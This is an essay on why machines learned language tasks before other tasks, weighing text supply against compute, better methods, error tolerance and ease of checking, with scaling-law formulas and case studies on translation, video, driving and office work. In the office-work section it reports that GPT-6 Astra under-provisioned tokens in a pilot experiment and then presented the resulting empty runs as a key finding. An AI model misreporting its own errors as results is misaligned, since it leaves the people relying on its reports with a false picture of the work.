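Models sometimes do well in a language with relatively little web text. *Skill Issue* (2026) compared how three models performed in different languages. By its measure, Chinese has about a twentieth as much web text as English, yet Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Ministral, from the French company Mistral, did almost as well in Chinese as in English. Google's Gemma did not. All three companies had access to the same public text, so the difference must come from how they used it or what other data they collected. All three models also did better in Malay than in Hebrew, although Malay has less text. A plausible reason is transfer from Indonesian, which is closely related to Malay.

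**Tokenization** matters too. Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues found in 2023 that the same passage could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. When a sentence takes more tokens, a model needs more computation to process it and can fit less of a document into its input. Scarce text is partly responsible for this difference, because developers usually choose tokens by how often strings of letters occur in the training data. Correcting for tokenization would therefore remove part of the effect of scarce text from a comparison between languages.

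**Measurement** is also weaker where text is scarce. Programs that identify languages often miss text in scripts other than Latin, so Common Crawl's figures for languages such as Khmer and Tigrinya are probably too low. Human ratings can also be unreliable when few raters are available, as with the doubtful WMT ratings for Maasai.

None of this affects the removal experiments, which used the same languages, tokens and tests with and without the translations. But the models were small, and Shao and colleagues tested only large European languages. The comparison between languages covers current models and very small languages, but can't isolate the cause. Since the two kinds of evidence agree, it is hard to argue that the supply of text was incidental.

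The evidence therefore supports a qualified version of the first reading of the claim, that text was necessary. To translate well, a model seems to need plentiful text in at least one language and some text that connects it to the other. Plentiful text in both usually helps but isn't necessary, as Maltese shows. The evidence can't establish that text contributed most, because comparing languages within the same model doesn't measure how much worse that model would have been with ten-year-old chips and methods. In the PaLM experiment, the 8-billion-parameter model was trained on as much text as the small one but with eight times the computation, and it scored higher without any translations than the small model did with all of them.

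## How much of the progress came from computing power and better methods?

Even without translations, the larger model in the PaLM experiment had plenty of ordinary text in each language to learn from, so its higher score doesn't show how far computing power can replace text in general. To study that trade-off, researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fit a formula to the models' losses.

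### A formula for size and text

The best-known formula comes from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then built a model called Chinchilla according to the results, so researchers call the formula the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to their results.

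- E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because nobody can know exactly how every sentence will continue.
- A/N^a is the extra loss from having a model of limited size.
- B/D^b is the extra loss from having limited text.

The constants DeepMind published were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of the points in a figure. The published constants fitted them badly and implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had used 20 for Chinchilla itself. One of DeepMind's lead authors later explained that the fitting program had stopped too early. The refitted formula agrees with the figure of 20:

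L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

A later check, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), also supports DeepMind's advice on how to balance size and text.

Suppose a developer has 1 billion tokens and can train a model of any size. As the model grows, the middle term shrinks towards zero, but the last term stays at 2085.43/1960, or 1.06, so the loss can't fall below 2.88. With 1 trillion tokens, the last term is 0.09 and the limit is 1.90. A loss of 2.88 means the model gives the correct token a probability of about 6% on (geometric) average, and 1.90 means about 15%. Similarly, a model with 1 billion parameters can't get below 2.17 however much text it trains on.

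Reaching the limit for 1 billion tokens takes little computing power if more text is available. By the same formula, a model with 325 million parameters reaches a loss of 2.88 after training on 6.5 billion tokens. That takes about 1.3 × 10^19 operations, roughly a 25,000th of what GPT-3 used. A developer with only 1 billion tokens could use as much computing power as GPT-3 did and do no better, at least with a single pass through the text.

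### Why the credit has no unique division

The table uses the same formula to compare a small and a large computing budget, each with a small and a large supply of text. It shows the lowest loss a developer could reach with one pass through the text and a well-chosen model size. The larger budget is about the size of GPT-3's.

| Computing budget | 1 billion tokens available | 1 trillion tokens available |
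|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^17 operations | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| 3 × 10^23 operations | 2.89 | 1.99 |

Going from the top left to the bottom right lowers the loss by 1.90. If the developer adds text first, the loss doesn't fall, because the developer lacks the computing power to process it. Computing power, added later, then accounts for the whole reduction. If the developer adds computing power first, it accounts for 53% of the reduction and text accounts for 47%. Both calculations are correct. Text and computing power are complements, meaning that each lowers the loss more when there is more of the other, so their shares depend on the order in which the developer adds them.

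The bottom-left figure probably overstates how much computing power helps. It is for a model with 50 trillion parameters trained on only 1 billion tokens, which is far outside the range of DeepMind's experiments. Besiroglu and colleagues also found that the formula underestimated the loss of models trained on very little text for their size.

The formula adds separate terms for model size and text, so it divides the loss uniquely between them. But training on more text also takes more computation, so this division doesn't separate the effect of computing power from that of text. Treating the effects of size and text as independent may also be too simple. *Skaling* (2026) reports that a formula in which the effects of size and text depend on each other predicts losses more accurately, with about half the error in one large set of training runs.

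### How much better methods contributed

Methods are a third input. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and added time as a variable to the Chinchilla formula. They assumed that better methods make each parameter and each token count for more by a constant percentage each year. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months.

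At that rate, better methods had the same effect between 2014 and 2023 as about 22,000 times more computation. Computation itself grew about a million-fold in the same period. To divide the credit, Ho and colleagues used Shapley values, which average each input's contribution over every possible order of adding the inputs. In the example above, this would give computing power 76% of the credit and text 24%. The table shows some of their results for real models, as percentages of the improvement. Recurrent networks, including an improved kind called LSTMs, are older designs that read a passage one token at a time.

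| Change | Larger models | More text | Better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 12.7 | 46.5 | 40.8 |
| LSTM (2016) to transformer (2018) | 79.3 | 0.0 | 20.8 |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-3 | 56.8 | 35.9 | 7.2 |
| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | 48.6 | 32.4 | 18.9 |

More text accounts for about a third of the progress over the whole period, but its share of a single step ranges from none to nearly half. Ho and colleagues summarise their results as 60% to 95% from scaling and 5% to 40% from methods, and they include text in scaling.

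These estimates are very rough. Older models were small and newer ones large, so it is hard to tell whether newer methods or greater size made the difference. The published version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* widens the range for the halving time to 2–22 months. The estimates also cover only pre-training, so they leave out gains from later stages such as reinforcement learning.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed the methods from small models one at a time to measure how much computation each saved. Most saved less than half. Multiplied together, the individual savings would make a model 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient.

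The researchers then trained transformers and LSTMs of increasing size and found that the transformer's advantage grew. To reach a modest loss, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation, and to reach a lower one it needed 29 times as much. Extending the trend to the computing budgets of 2023 gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold from three sources:

- switching from LSTMs to transformers saved 352-fold;
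- training on more text per parameter, as the Chinchilla law recommends, saved 3.7-fold;
- all the other changes they counted saved 2.6-fold.

On a logarithmic scale, the first two make up 88% of the gain. The 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation, since the largest LSTM in the experiment had about 20 million parameters, and it depends heavily on the exact slope of the trend. Ho and colleagues estimated only about a 7-fold gain for the transformer, with a range from 3 to 46. But if gains do grow with scale, much of what looks like steady invention came from spending more on a few inventions.

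Part of the gain from a better scaling formula came from using more text. OpenAI's earlier formula allocated most of any extra computation to larger models, and GPT-3 was trained on only 1.7 tokens per parameter. DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla later outperformed its 280-billion-parameter Gopher with a similar amount of computation because Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text. Developers needed a better method to discover this, but they also needed the extra text to apply it.

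### Better text as a better method

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't distinguish between learning more from the same text and choosing better text. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that improvements in data have mattered far more than most changes to the models themselves. Anson Ho has since moved towards this view. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he writes that better data and a few changes whose value grows with scale may account for most of the measured progress, though he isn't sure the numbers add up.

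Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea experimentally. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published method for building and training a model and one public text collection, and trained models on different combinations of the two. They compared the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions, mostly multiple choice. Using the 2025 text instead of the 2019 text cut the computation needed 12-fold, while using the 2025 method instead of the 2019 method cut it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent.

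The 2019 collection contained about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection was much larger, and its makers had trained a program to predict which pages would improve a model. Most of the collections were selected from Common Crawl, so much of the gain came from picking better pages out of an existing stock. That gain could count as coming from either text or method, depending on the definition, because a filter is software but works only if there is a lot of text to choose from.

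The comparison is also biased against methods in two ways. It started from GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it left out the change that Gundlach and colleagues consider the largest. It also used at most 10^19 operations to train each model. Patel and Han point out that many inventions mainly kept training from failing in much larger models, a benefit that small experiments can't measure. Careful filtering may also matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too.

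Another way to get better text is to have a model write it. Ho's example is DistilBERT, a small model that learned by imitating BERT and kept 97% of its abilities for about 3% of the training computation. But BERT first had to learn from human-written text.

### Making a small amount of text go further

A developer who can't get more text can train on the same text again. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models to measure the effect of repetition. Their experiment is the source of the rule that four passes over the same text are nearly as good as an equal amount of fresh text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained four times on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

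They describe the value of repetition with the formula

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

where U is the number of different tokens, R the number of passes after the first, and D′ the amount of fresh text that would be just as useful. They estimated R* at about 15. Four passes are then worth 3.7 passes' worth of fresh text, and sixteen are worth 10.5. Even endless repetition is worth no more than 16 times the original text.

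Repetition also takes a lot of computation. With 100 million tokens, about what one filtered web collection has for Basque or Slovenian, the best results took around 7,000 times as much computation as a normal single pass, and the loss fell by more than half. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding computer code to English text can help as much as doubling the English text, even on tasks that involve no code.

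Their formula overestimates the value of heavy repetition because it leaves out the harm repetition can do. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, report that about a quarter of the runs with repeated text that they could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text. The second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text, but at the usual ratio of text to model size, the average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after about four or five passes. With 500 million tokens, Chai and Xiong's fitted formula predicts the best result from a model with 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 passes. Using more computation than that, within the range they studied, makes the model worse. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) also finds that each extra pass does more damage than the last, particularly to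 large models trained on little text.

This limit depends on the training method. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model a developer could train with 200 million tokens and unlimited computation. With ordinary methods, the best loss was 3.75. Larger models or more passes through the text eventually raised the loss because the models memorised the text instead of learning general patterns.

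The researchers increased weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero during training and discourages memorising, to about 30 times its usual strength. Larger models then kept improving, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. The researchers also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which lowered the estimated limit to 3.17. Ordinary methods would need 5.17 times as much text to match that.

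Even without extrapolation, using five models of 1.4 billion parameters each gave the same benefit as having 3.75 times as much text. Together the models had 35 parameters for every token of training text, so a developer with 1 trillion tokens would need 35 trillion parameters to keep the same ratio. A single small model can learn to imitate the group and keep most of the benefit, but the developer still has to train the group first.

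Kim and colleagues also tried the approach on mathematical text. Eight models trained on 4 billion tokens, with their predictions averaged, scored higher than one model trained on 73 billion tokens in the usual way. All the models had already been pre-trained on other text, so the result is about adding a specialty with little text and doesn't show that a model could be trained from scratch on so little.

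Other researchers change the training task. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that hiding random words in the input helps a model learn more from repeated text. It also describes evidence that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in missing words in any order, can do better than ordinary ones when text is repeated many times.

### The words a child hears

Children learn to talk from far fewer words than language models train on. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) cites an estimate that children hear 2 million to 7 million words a year, or 26 million to 91 million by age 13. At 0.8 words per token, GPT-3 trained on about 240 billion words and DeepSeek-V4 on about 26 trillion. A child hearing 7 million words a year would need nearly 4 million years to hear as many words as DeepSeek-V4 trained on.

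In the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition, researchers train a language model on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that the most successful entries changed the network's design or the training task. One winner was a diffusion language model. For that round, the organisers also limited how many times a model could train on the same text, because in 2024 more passes had improved results, which favoured teams with more computing power. The fourth round kept the word limits and added a category for English, Dutch and Chinese (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*).

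The models still can't reliably learn a new task from instructions or examples in the prompt, an ability that made GPT-3 useful. The organisers wanted to test entries this way instead of fine-tuning them for each task, but concluded that the models had been trained on too little text. They cite earlier research in which the parts of a network that learn from the prompt developed only after 2.5 billion to 5 billion tokens. A model trained on a small corpus can still know a good deal of grammar and learn to classify from labelled examples.

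The comparison with children isn't entirely fair, because a child sees and handles the things people talk about, gets answers to questions, and has a brain shaped by evolution. But giving models some of these advantages hasn't closed the gap so far. In 2024, no entry beat the organisers' own models trained on pictures and text. In 2025, entries that could interact with a larger model generally scored lower than those trained only on existing text.

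Children learn language from far fewer words, which shows that the need for trillions comes from present methods and not from language itself. The claim that text was necessary therefore applies to the methods people had, and it could become less true as methods improve.

### Was the text useless without transformers and large clusters?

One objection to Barnett's explanation is that plentiful text was of little use until developers had transformers and large clusters of chips. The table of budgets partly supports this objection, because a thousand times more text made no difference to the developer with the small budget. GPT-3's developers also had more filtered text than they used.

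But text was useful well before the transformer. In 2007, Google's translations, which relied on word counts, improved with every addition of text. The network that Howard and Ruder trained on Wikipedia in 2018, which greatly reduced the need for labeled examples, was an LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that computing budgets for notable models grew about fourfold a year. At that rate, if transformers needed 352 times less computation than LSTMs at 2023 budgets, progress without them would have been delayed by about four years. With Ho and colleagues' estimate of a 7-fold saving in computation, the delay would have been less than a year and a half. Both figures assume that LSTMs would have kept improving with scale and that developers would have kept paying for the extra computation.

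The usual reply to the objection is that without the text, transformers trained on large clusters would have had nothing to learn from. This reply is stronger than the objection, because a shortage of text is harder to wait out than a shortage of computing power. A developer with 1 billion tokens could repeat them, but by Muennighoff and colleagues' generous formula, that would be equivalent to having at most 16 billion different tokens. Kim and colleagues' methods use data about five times as efficiently as ordinary training, but that comparison already includes repetition, so the two gains can't be multiplied. Neither would bring the developer close to GPT-3's 300 billion tokens, however fast chips improved. Researchers would have needed much better methods of learning from little text, or another source of data.

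The reply applies less well to classification. BERT did well after training on 3.3 billion words, a tiny fraction of the text online. Machines might therefore have learned to sort complaints and reviews at about the same time even if the web had been a hundredth of its size.

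## Did language tasks have advantages other than plentiful data?

If machines could have learned to sort reviews from a hundredth of the web's text, quantity can't be the only reason they learned language tasks early. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert names two other advantages that language has over robotics. Lambert (2023), in *Can robotics take off like GenAI?*, observes that language is purely digital and highly structured. With other common explanations, that gives the data explanation five rivals:

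- Language tasks need no hardware. A developer can run thousands of attempts at once and copy the finished model to new users at almost no cost.
- Text consists of discrete symbols, and people have already done the abstracting. Someone who writes "the ferry is late" has watched a harbour, ignored the gulls and checked a timetable.
- Many errors are cheap. A diner who finds an odd word on a translated menu can usually guess what it means.
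- Results are quick to evaluate. A program can compute BLEU for thousands of translations in seconds, so researchers can test many ideas in a week.
- Evolution made movement easy for people but hard to engineer.

All five predict that machines will learn language before housework, and so does the data explanation. Comparing language with household robots therefore can't distinguish between these explanations, and testing them requires fields where they make different predictions.

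### Moravec's paradox

The point about evolution is known as Moravec's paradox. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to get computers to match adults at intelligence tests or draughts than to match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He thought this was because evolution had refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. We don't notice how hard it is to pick up a cup because our brains do it so well. Lambert points out that the paradox rests on observation rather than theory, so it doesn't explain what makes movement hard.

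Image recognition is a good test because vision evolved long before language. The paradox predicts that machines would learn to recognise images late, while the data explanation predicts that they would learn once there were enough labelled pictures. In 2012 a neural network trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs easily won ImageNet, the main object-recognition competition. By 2015, a year before neural networks took over translation, the best network made fewer errors on that test than a person who had practised for it.

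The paradox may still hold for movement, but it overlaps with the data explanation because people rarely write down what they do without thinking. A written account of tying a shoelace, for example, leaves out most of what the fingers do. General models are also getting better at controlling robots, at least in simulation. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a test with a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for the previous version and ahead of most systems built for robots.

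### Why hasn't video taught what text has?

Video is plentiful too. Yang, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, note that a model can learn from text or video by predicting what comes next, yet language models had changed practical work while video models had mostly stayed in entertainment. In a podcast, Midha and Song (2024) put the training data of one video model at the equivalent of hundreds of trillions of tokens, about as much as Villalobos and colleagues' estimate for all usable public text. The video figure comes from the model's developer and depends heavily on how one converts pictures into tokens, but a shortage of video clearly doesn't explain why video models have had less practical effect.

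Levine (2025), in *Language Models in Plato's Cave*, asks why video hasn't had the same effect. Sergey Levine is a professor at Berkeley and a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, a robotics company. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Video contains far more information about the physical world than text does. If predicting data were enough to learn how the world works, video models should know at least as much as language models.
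2. Video models make realistic clips, but they don't solve complex problems or reason as language models do.
3. People produce text, whereas cameras produce video. A language model can copy the results of human thinking without having to work them out from observation.

Levine argues that human minds produced the text on the internet and that language models partly reconstruct the mind from it, much as a prisoner in Plato's cave might infer objects from their shadows. If so, training on text works best where people have written down their thinking, and it may not give a model the human ability to learn from new experience.

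Text can state a fact in far fewer bytes than video needs to show it. The sentence "The ferry leaves at noon on Sundays" takes up 35 bytes. A minute of uncompressed high-definition video of the ferry leaving takes up about 11 billion, and it doesn't show that the ferry leaves at noon every Sunday. A model would need several weeks of video to work that out, and much of what it learned to predict, such as the movement of the waves, the clouds and the passengers' coats, would have no bearing on the timetable.

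Discrete symbols also make uncertainty easier to represent. If a ferry might turn left or right, a language model can give the words "left" and "right" a probability of 50% each. A simple video model that minimises its average error does best by predicting a blur between the two turns. Developers have largely solved the blurring with diffusion models, which produce one sharp possibility at a time, but keeping a scene consistent is still difficult. Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* describes a generated video in which a dog runs behind a love seat and loses its collar, and the love seat then becomes a sofa.

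Some evidence counts against Levine's second premise. *Rethinking Visual Intelligence*, a 2026 conference paper, compares a video model with a language model after a little extra training on the same visual puzzles, presented to each model in a form that suits it. The video model needed fewer examples to learn the puzzles. So video pre-training teaches skills that carry over to new tasks, though these tasks were grids, games and mazes, which favour a model that works with pictures. Video models are also much newer than language models and may improve with more computing power.

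Text is a good shortcut only to knowledge that people have put into words. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* argues that manipulating symbols can't solve many physical problems, such as untying a knot.

Video is therefore a problem for an explanation that counts only bytes. A defender of the data explanation can reply that what matters is how many human decisions the data records. A writer chooses every word in a text, whereas nobody chooses most of the pixels in a video. I think this version of the explanation is better than the one that counts bytes, but it is harder to test because there is no agreed way to count decisions.

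### Self-driving cars

Driving also had a lot of data, but its automation was slow. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009, according to a news report that Human Progress quotes. By January 2020 its cars had driven 20 million miles on public roads, and that October it opened a driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area. That took eleven years, while translation took about eight to go from the first large neural systems to rough parity with professionals in some language pairs.

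Waymo's service gave 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that this rose to 250,000 in April 2025 and 500,000 in March 2026. In its *2025 year in review* (2025), Waymo expected to reach a million a week by the end of 2026, but in mid-November 2026 it was still describing the total as "over half a million". Weekly driverless miles had grown by about half since the spring, to 6 million, but Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of the miles in California carry no passenger.

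Low tolerance for errors explains much of the delay in driverless cars. Waymo calculates that over 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. That implies about one such crash every 260,000 miles for human drivers and one every 1.5 million for Waymo. Developers therefore had to outperform drivers who rarely hurt anyone. Translation systems had a much lower standard to meet, because professional translators often make errors, as WMT's raters found.

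Safety is also slow to measure. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out how far a car would have to drive without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher than the human one. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the answer is

−ln(0.05) / (1.09 × 10^−8) ≈ 275 million miles

which is about as far as Waymo's cars had driven without a driver by the middle of 2026. A researcher can test a new translation system in an afternoon.

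However, tasks with less tolerance for errors need more data, because developers need examples of rare situations. Even a huge collection of ordinary driving contains few of these, and it may include little data on closed lanes or school buses. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from its freeways after the company's cars entered construction zones, and Waymo stopped using freeways across the United States. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that one of two recalls followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's signal, and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Regulators are also investigating Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses, mostly after the company had installed a software fix.

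Tesla's record is another reason to doubt that the amount of data determines how quickly a task is automated. By early 2025, its customers had driven about 3 billion miles with its driver-assistance software, while Waymo had logged fewer than 60 million driverless miles. Yet InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reports that, around spring 2026, Tesla's taxis operated only in Austin and few ran without a human safety monitor. The comparison is imperfect because the companies use different sensors and Tesla's miles had a person at the wheel.

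Hardware matters more for the spread of automation than for learning. Waymo's fleet had 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). At half a million rides a week, each car provides about 16 rides a day, so doubling the service means building thousands more cars. By contrast, a developer can offer a translation model to twice as many people by renting more chips.

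### Office and research work

Office work is digital, and a colleague can correct most mistakes before they do harm. The web is also full of reports, charts and research papers. If those advantages were enough, machines should have automated office work soon after they automated translation.

In the October 2026 round of Epoch AI's tests on its own work, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results against the standard they expect of employees, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model. The two leading models averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

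The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart when it was asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and given many examples.

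In the next round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

The difficulty of checking some work explains this pattern well. A program can test whether code runs, but not whether a chart shows what it is meant to show or whether an experiment is worth doing. A lack of data can also explain the pattern, because the web has many finished papers but few records of how researchers chose their questions or abandoned bad drafts. The low stakes of errors in language tasks don't explain it at all.

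Part of the gap comes from a stricter standard for automation. Translation companies count a machine draft that a person corrects as automation, and by that standard Epoch has also automated some of its work. Epoch dropped a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

### Task lengths in different fields

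METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, offers a way to compare fields on one scale. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates it for nine existing benchmarks and for Tesla's driver-assistance software. For most benchmarks it uses the formula

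odds of success = e^(β × log₂(h/t))

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and β describes how quickly longer tasks get harder. When a benchmark publishes only an overall score, METR assumes a β of about 0.6. A model with a one-hour horizon would then complete about 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

| Field | Time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
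| Software, contest mathematics and science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving (Tesla) | Not comparable with the others | About 20 months |

For driving, METR converted the average distance between human takeovers into time. It warns that Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla. It also tried video, but clip length hardly affected how difficult the questions were. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model, answered 81.7% of questions on clips under two minutes and 67.4% on clips of 30 to 60 minutes.

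Ease of checking doesn't explain the order in which these tasks improved. Programs score computer-use tasks automatically, much as they score code, yet computer use was about two years behind coding. The amount of data fits this gap better, because programmers publish their code and hardly anyone publishes recordings of mouse clicks. Models also often failed because they clicked inaccurately, though they did badly even on a test that let them read the text behind a web page. But the amount of data doesn't explain why driving improved most slowly, since driving had plenty of data.

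Models have since improved quickly at using computers. OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) gives Anthropic's figure of 89.3% for Fable 5.2 on version 2.1. Because the versions differ, the gap between the scores isn't a direct measure of progress. Automatic scoring may have made up for the missing recordings by letting models practise.

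The comparison is a weak test of whether ease of checking matters, because nearly all its fields are easy to check. METR acknowledges that benchmark tasks are easy to score, and therefore easy to improve on through reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports much lower performance on messier tasks. METR's current page on the subject, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, still relies on the 2025 comparison for other fields.

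### Which explanation survives?

The table sets the main cases side by side. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Field | Data volume | Tolerance for errors | Speed of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation and classification | Very large | High in everyday use | Fast |
| Recognising objects in photographs | Large | High in everyday use | Fast |
| Software | Very large | Fairly high, since tests catch many errors | Fast |
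| Using a computer | Small at first | Fairly high | Late, then fast |
| Office and research work | Many finished products, few records of the process | Fairly high | Partial |
| Driving | Large | Very low | Slow |

Tolerance for errors is the strongest separate explanation, because it accounts for the slow progress of driving, which data volume does not. It can't replace data as an explanation, though. If tolerance for errors determined which tasks were automated first, robots should have learned to fold laundry in people's homes before they learned to drive in traffic, since dropping a sock harms nobody. Instead, driverless taxis reached half a million rides a week before robots learned to fold laundry in homes.

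The idea that text is already abstracted is also still credible, but mainly as a correction to how one counts data. Ease of checking remains a plausible explanation for office work. Six fields are too few to settle which causes mattered, especially since they also differ in when serious work began and how much developers spent. Someone who knows the outcomes can make several combinations of causes fit all six.

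## How is transfer from cheap data measured?

To measure how far cheap data can make up for missing target data, researchers vary the amount of cheap data, the amount of target data or the size of the model, and keep everything else fixed. Comparing whole fields can't show this. Howard and Ruder ran a small experiment of this kind when they measured how many labelled film reviews pre-training could replace. Later researchers turned such comparisons into formulas, which could in principle predict how much robot data a given amount of web text or video can replace.

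### From English to Python

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much a model learning Python code benefits from earlier training on English text. They trained some transformers only on Python, and others first on 24 billion characters of English from web pages, books and Wikipedia, then on Python. The models and the Python datasets each ranged over about four orders of magnitude in size, and they trained every model until it stopped improving on held-out Python.

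Pre-training on English let a model reach a given loss with less Python. The researchers worked out how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach that loss from scratch, and called this amount the effective data transferred, D_T. When Python was scarce, D_T closely followed the formula

D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

where D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning and N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that represent the vocabulary and word positions. For transfer from English to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

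For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, this gives

D_T ≈ 19,000 × 9.7 × 774 ≈ 142 million characters

which is about 470 times the Python the model actually trained on. Hernandez and colleagues read a figure of about 1,000 times off their graph for the same case, so the formula can be wrong by a factor of two. With 30 million characters of Python, D_T rises to 326 million, but that is only about 11 times what the developer already has. Each tenfold increase in Python reduces the multiplier by a factor of 6.6.

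Larger models benefit more from pre-training. Making the model ten times larger raises D_T 2.4-fold, about as much as collecting 100 times more Python. When Python was scarce, models trained from scratch stopped improving with size, while pre-trained models kept improving. This is encouraging for fields with little data, because it is usually easier to buy computing power than to collect more recordings of a rare task.

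Pre-training on more similar data also helped. When half the pre-training data was code in other programming languages, k rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096. That makes the multiplier for the 40-million-parameter model about 1,800 with 300,000 characters of Python and 28 with 30 million.

English web pages contain some Python, so the models might have been learning from that and not from English. Hidden Python equal to about 0.3% of the text would have explained how well the larger models performed before fine-tuning. To test this, the researchers added Python equal to 0.3% of the text. If hidden Python were the explanation, this should have doubled the effective data. Instead, the effective data rose 4.5-fold, which suggests that most of the benefit came from other text.

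### When pre-training stops helping

Hernandez and colleagues also found cases where pre-training made the final model worse. With more than 100 million characters of Python, models with 1 million parameters did better if they had never trained on English. The pre-trained models still did worse with 10 or 100 times as much Python as a model of their size needs to get within 1% of its best possible loss. The researchers called this ossification, because pre-training seemed to change the parameters in ways that further training couldn't fully undo. However, they did little tuning of the training settings, and larger models might behave differently.

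Too much pre-training can cause a related problem. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, from different points in its pre-training. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse on several standard tests than the version trained on 2.3 trillion, although it had been the better model before fine-tuning. In much smaller models, adding the same amount of random noise to the parameters did more damage the longer the model had been pre-trained. The researchers didn't see the decline in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

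More often, pre-training stops making a difference. Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, pre-trained a 3-billion-parameter model on web text and fine-tuned it to translate from English. With the full translation datasets, which ranged from 312 million tokens for Romanian to 21 billion for French, pre-training improved the translations little or not at all. Most robotics tasks have far less data than that, so ossification is not an immediate problem for robotics.

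### A gap that cheap data can't close

The formula for D_T leaves out how much cheap data the model trained on, because Hernandez and colleagues kept the English text fixed. A robotics developer with practically unlimited web text therefore can't use the formula to predict whether training on more of it would keep helping.

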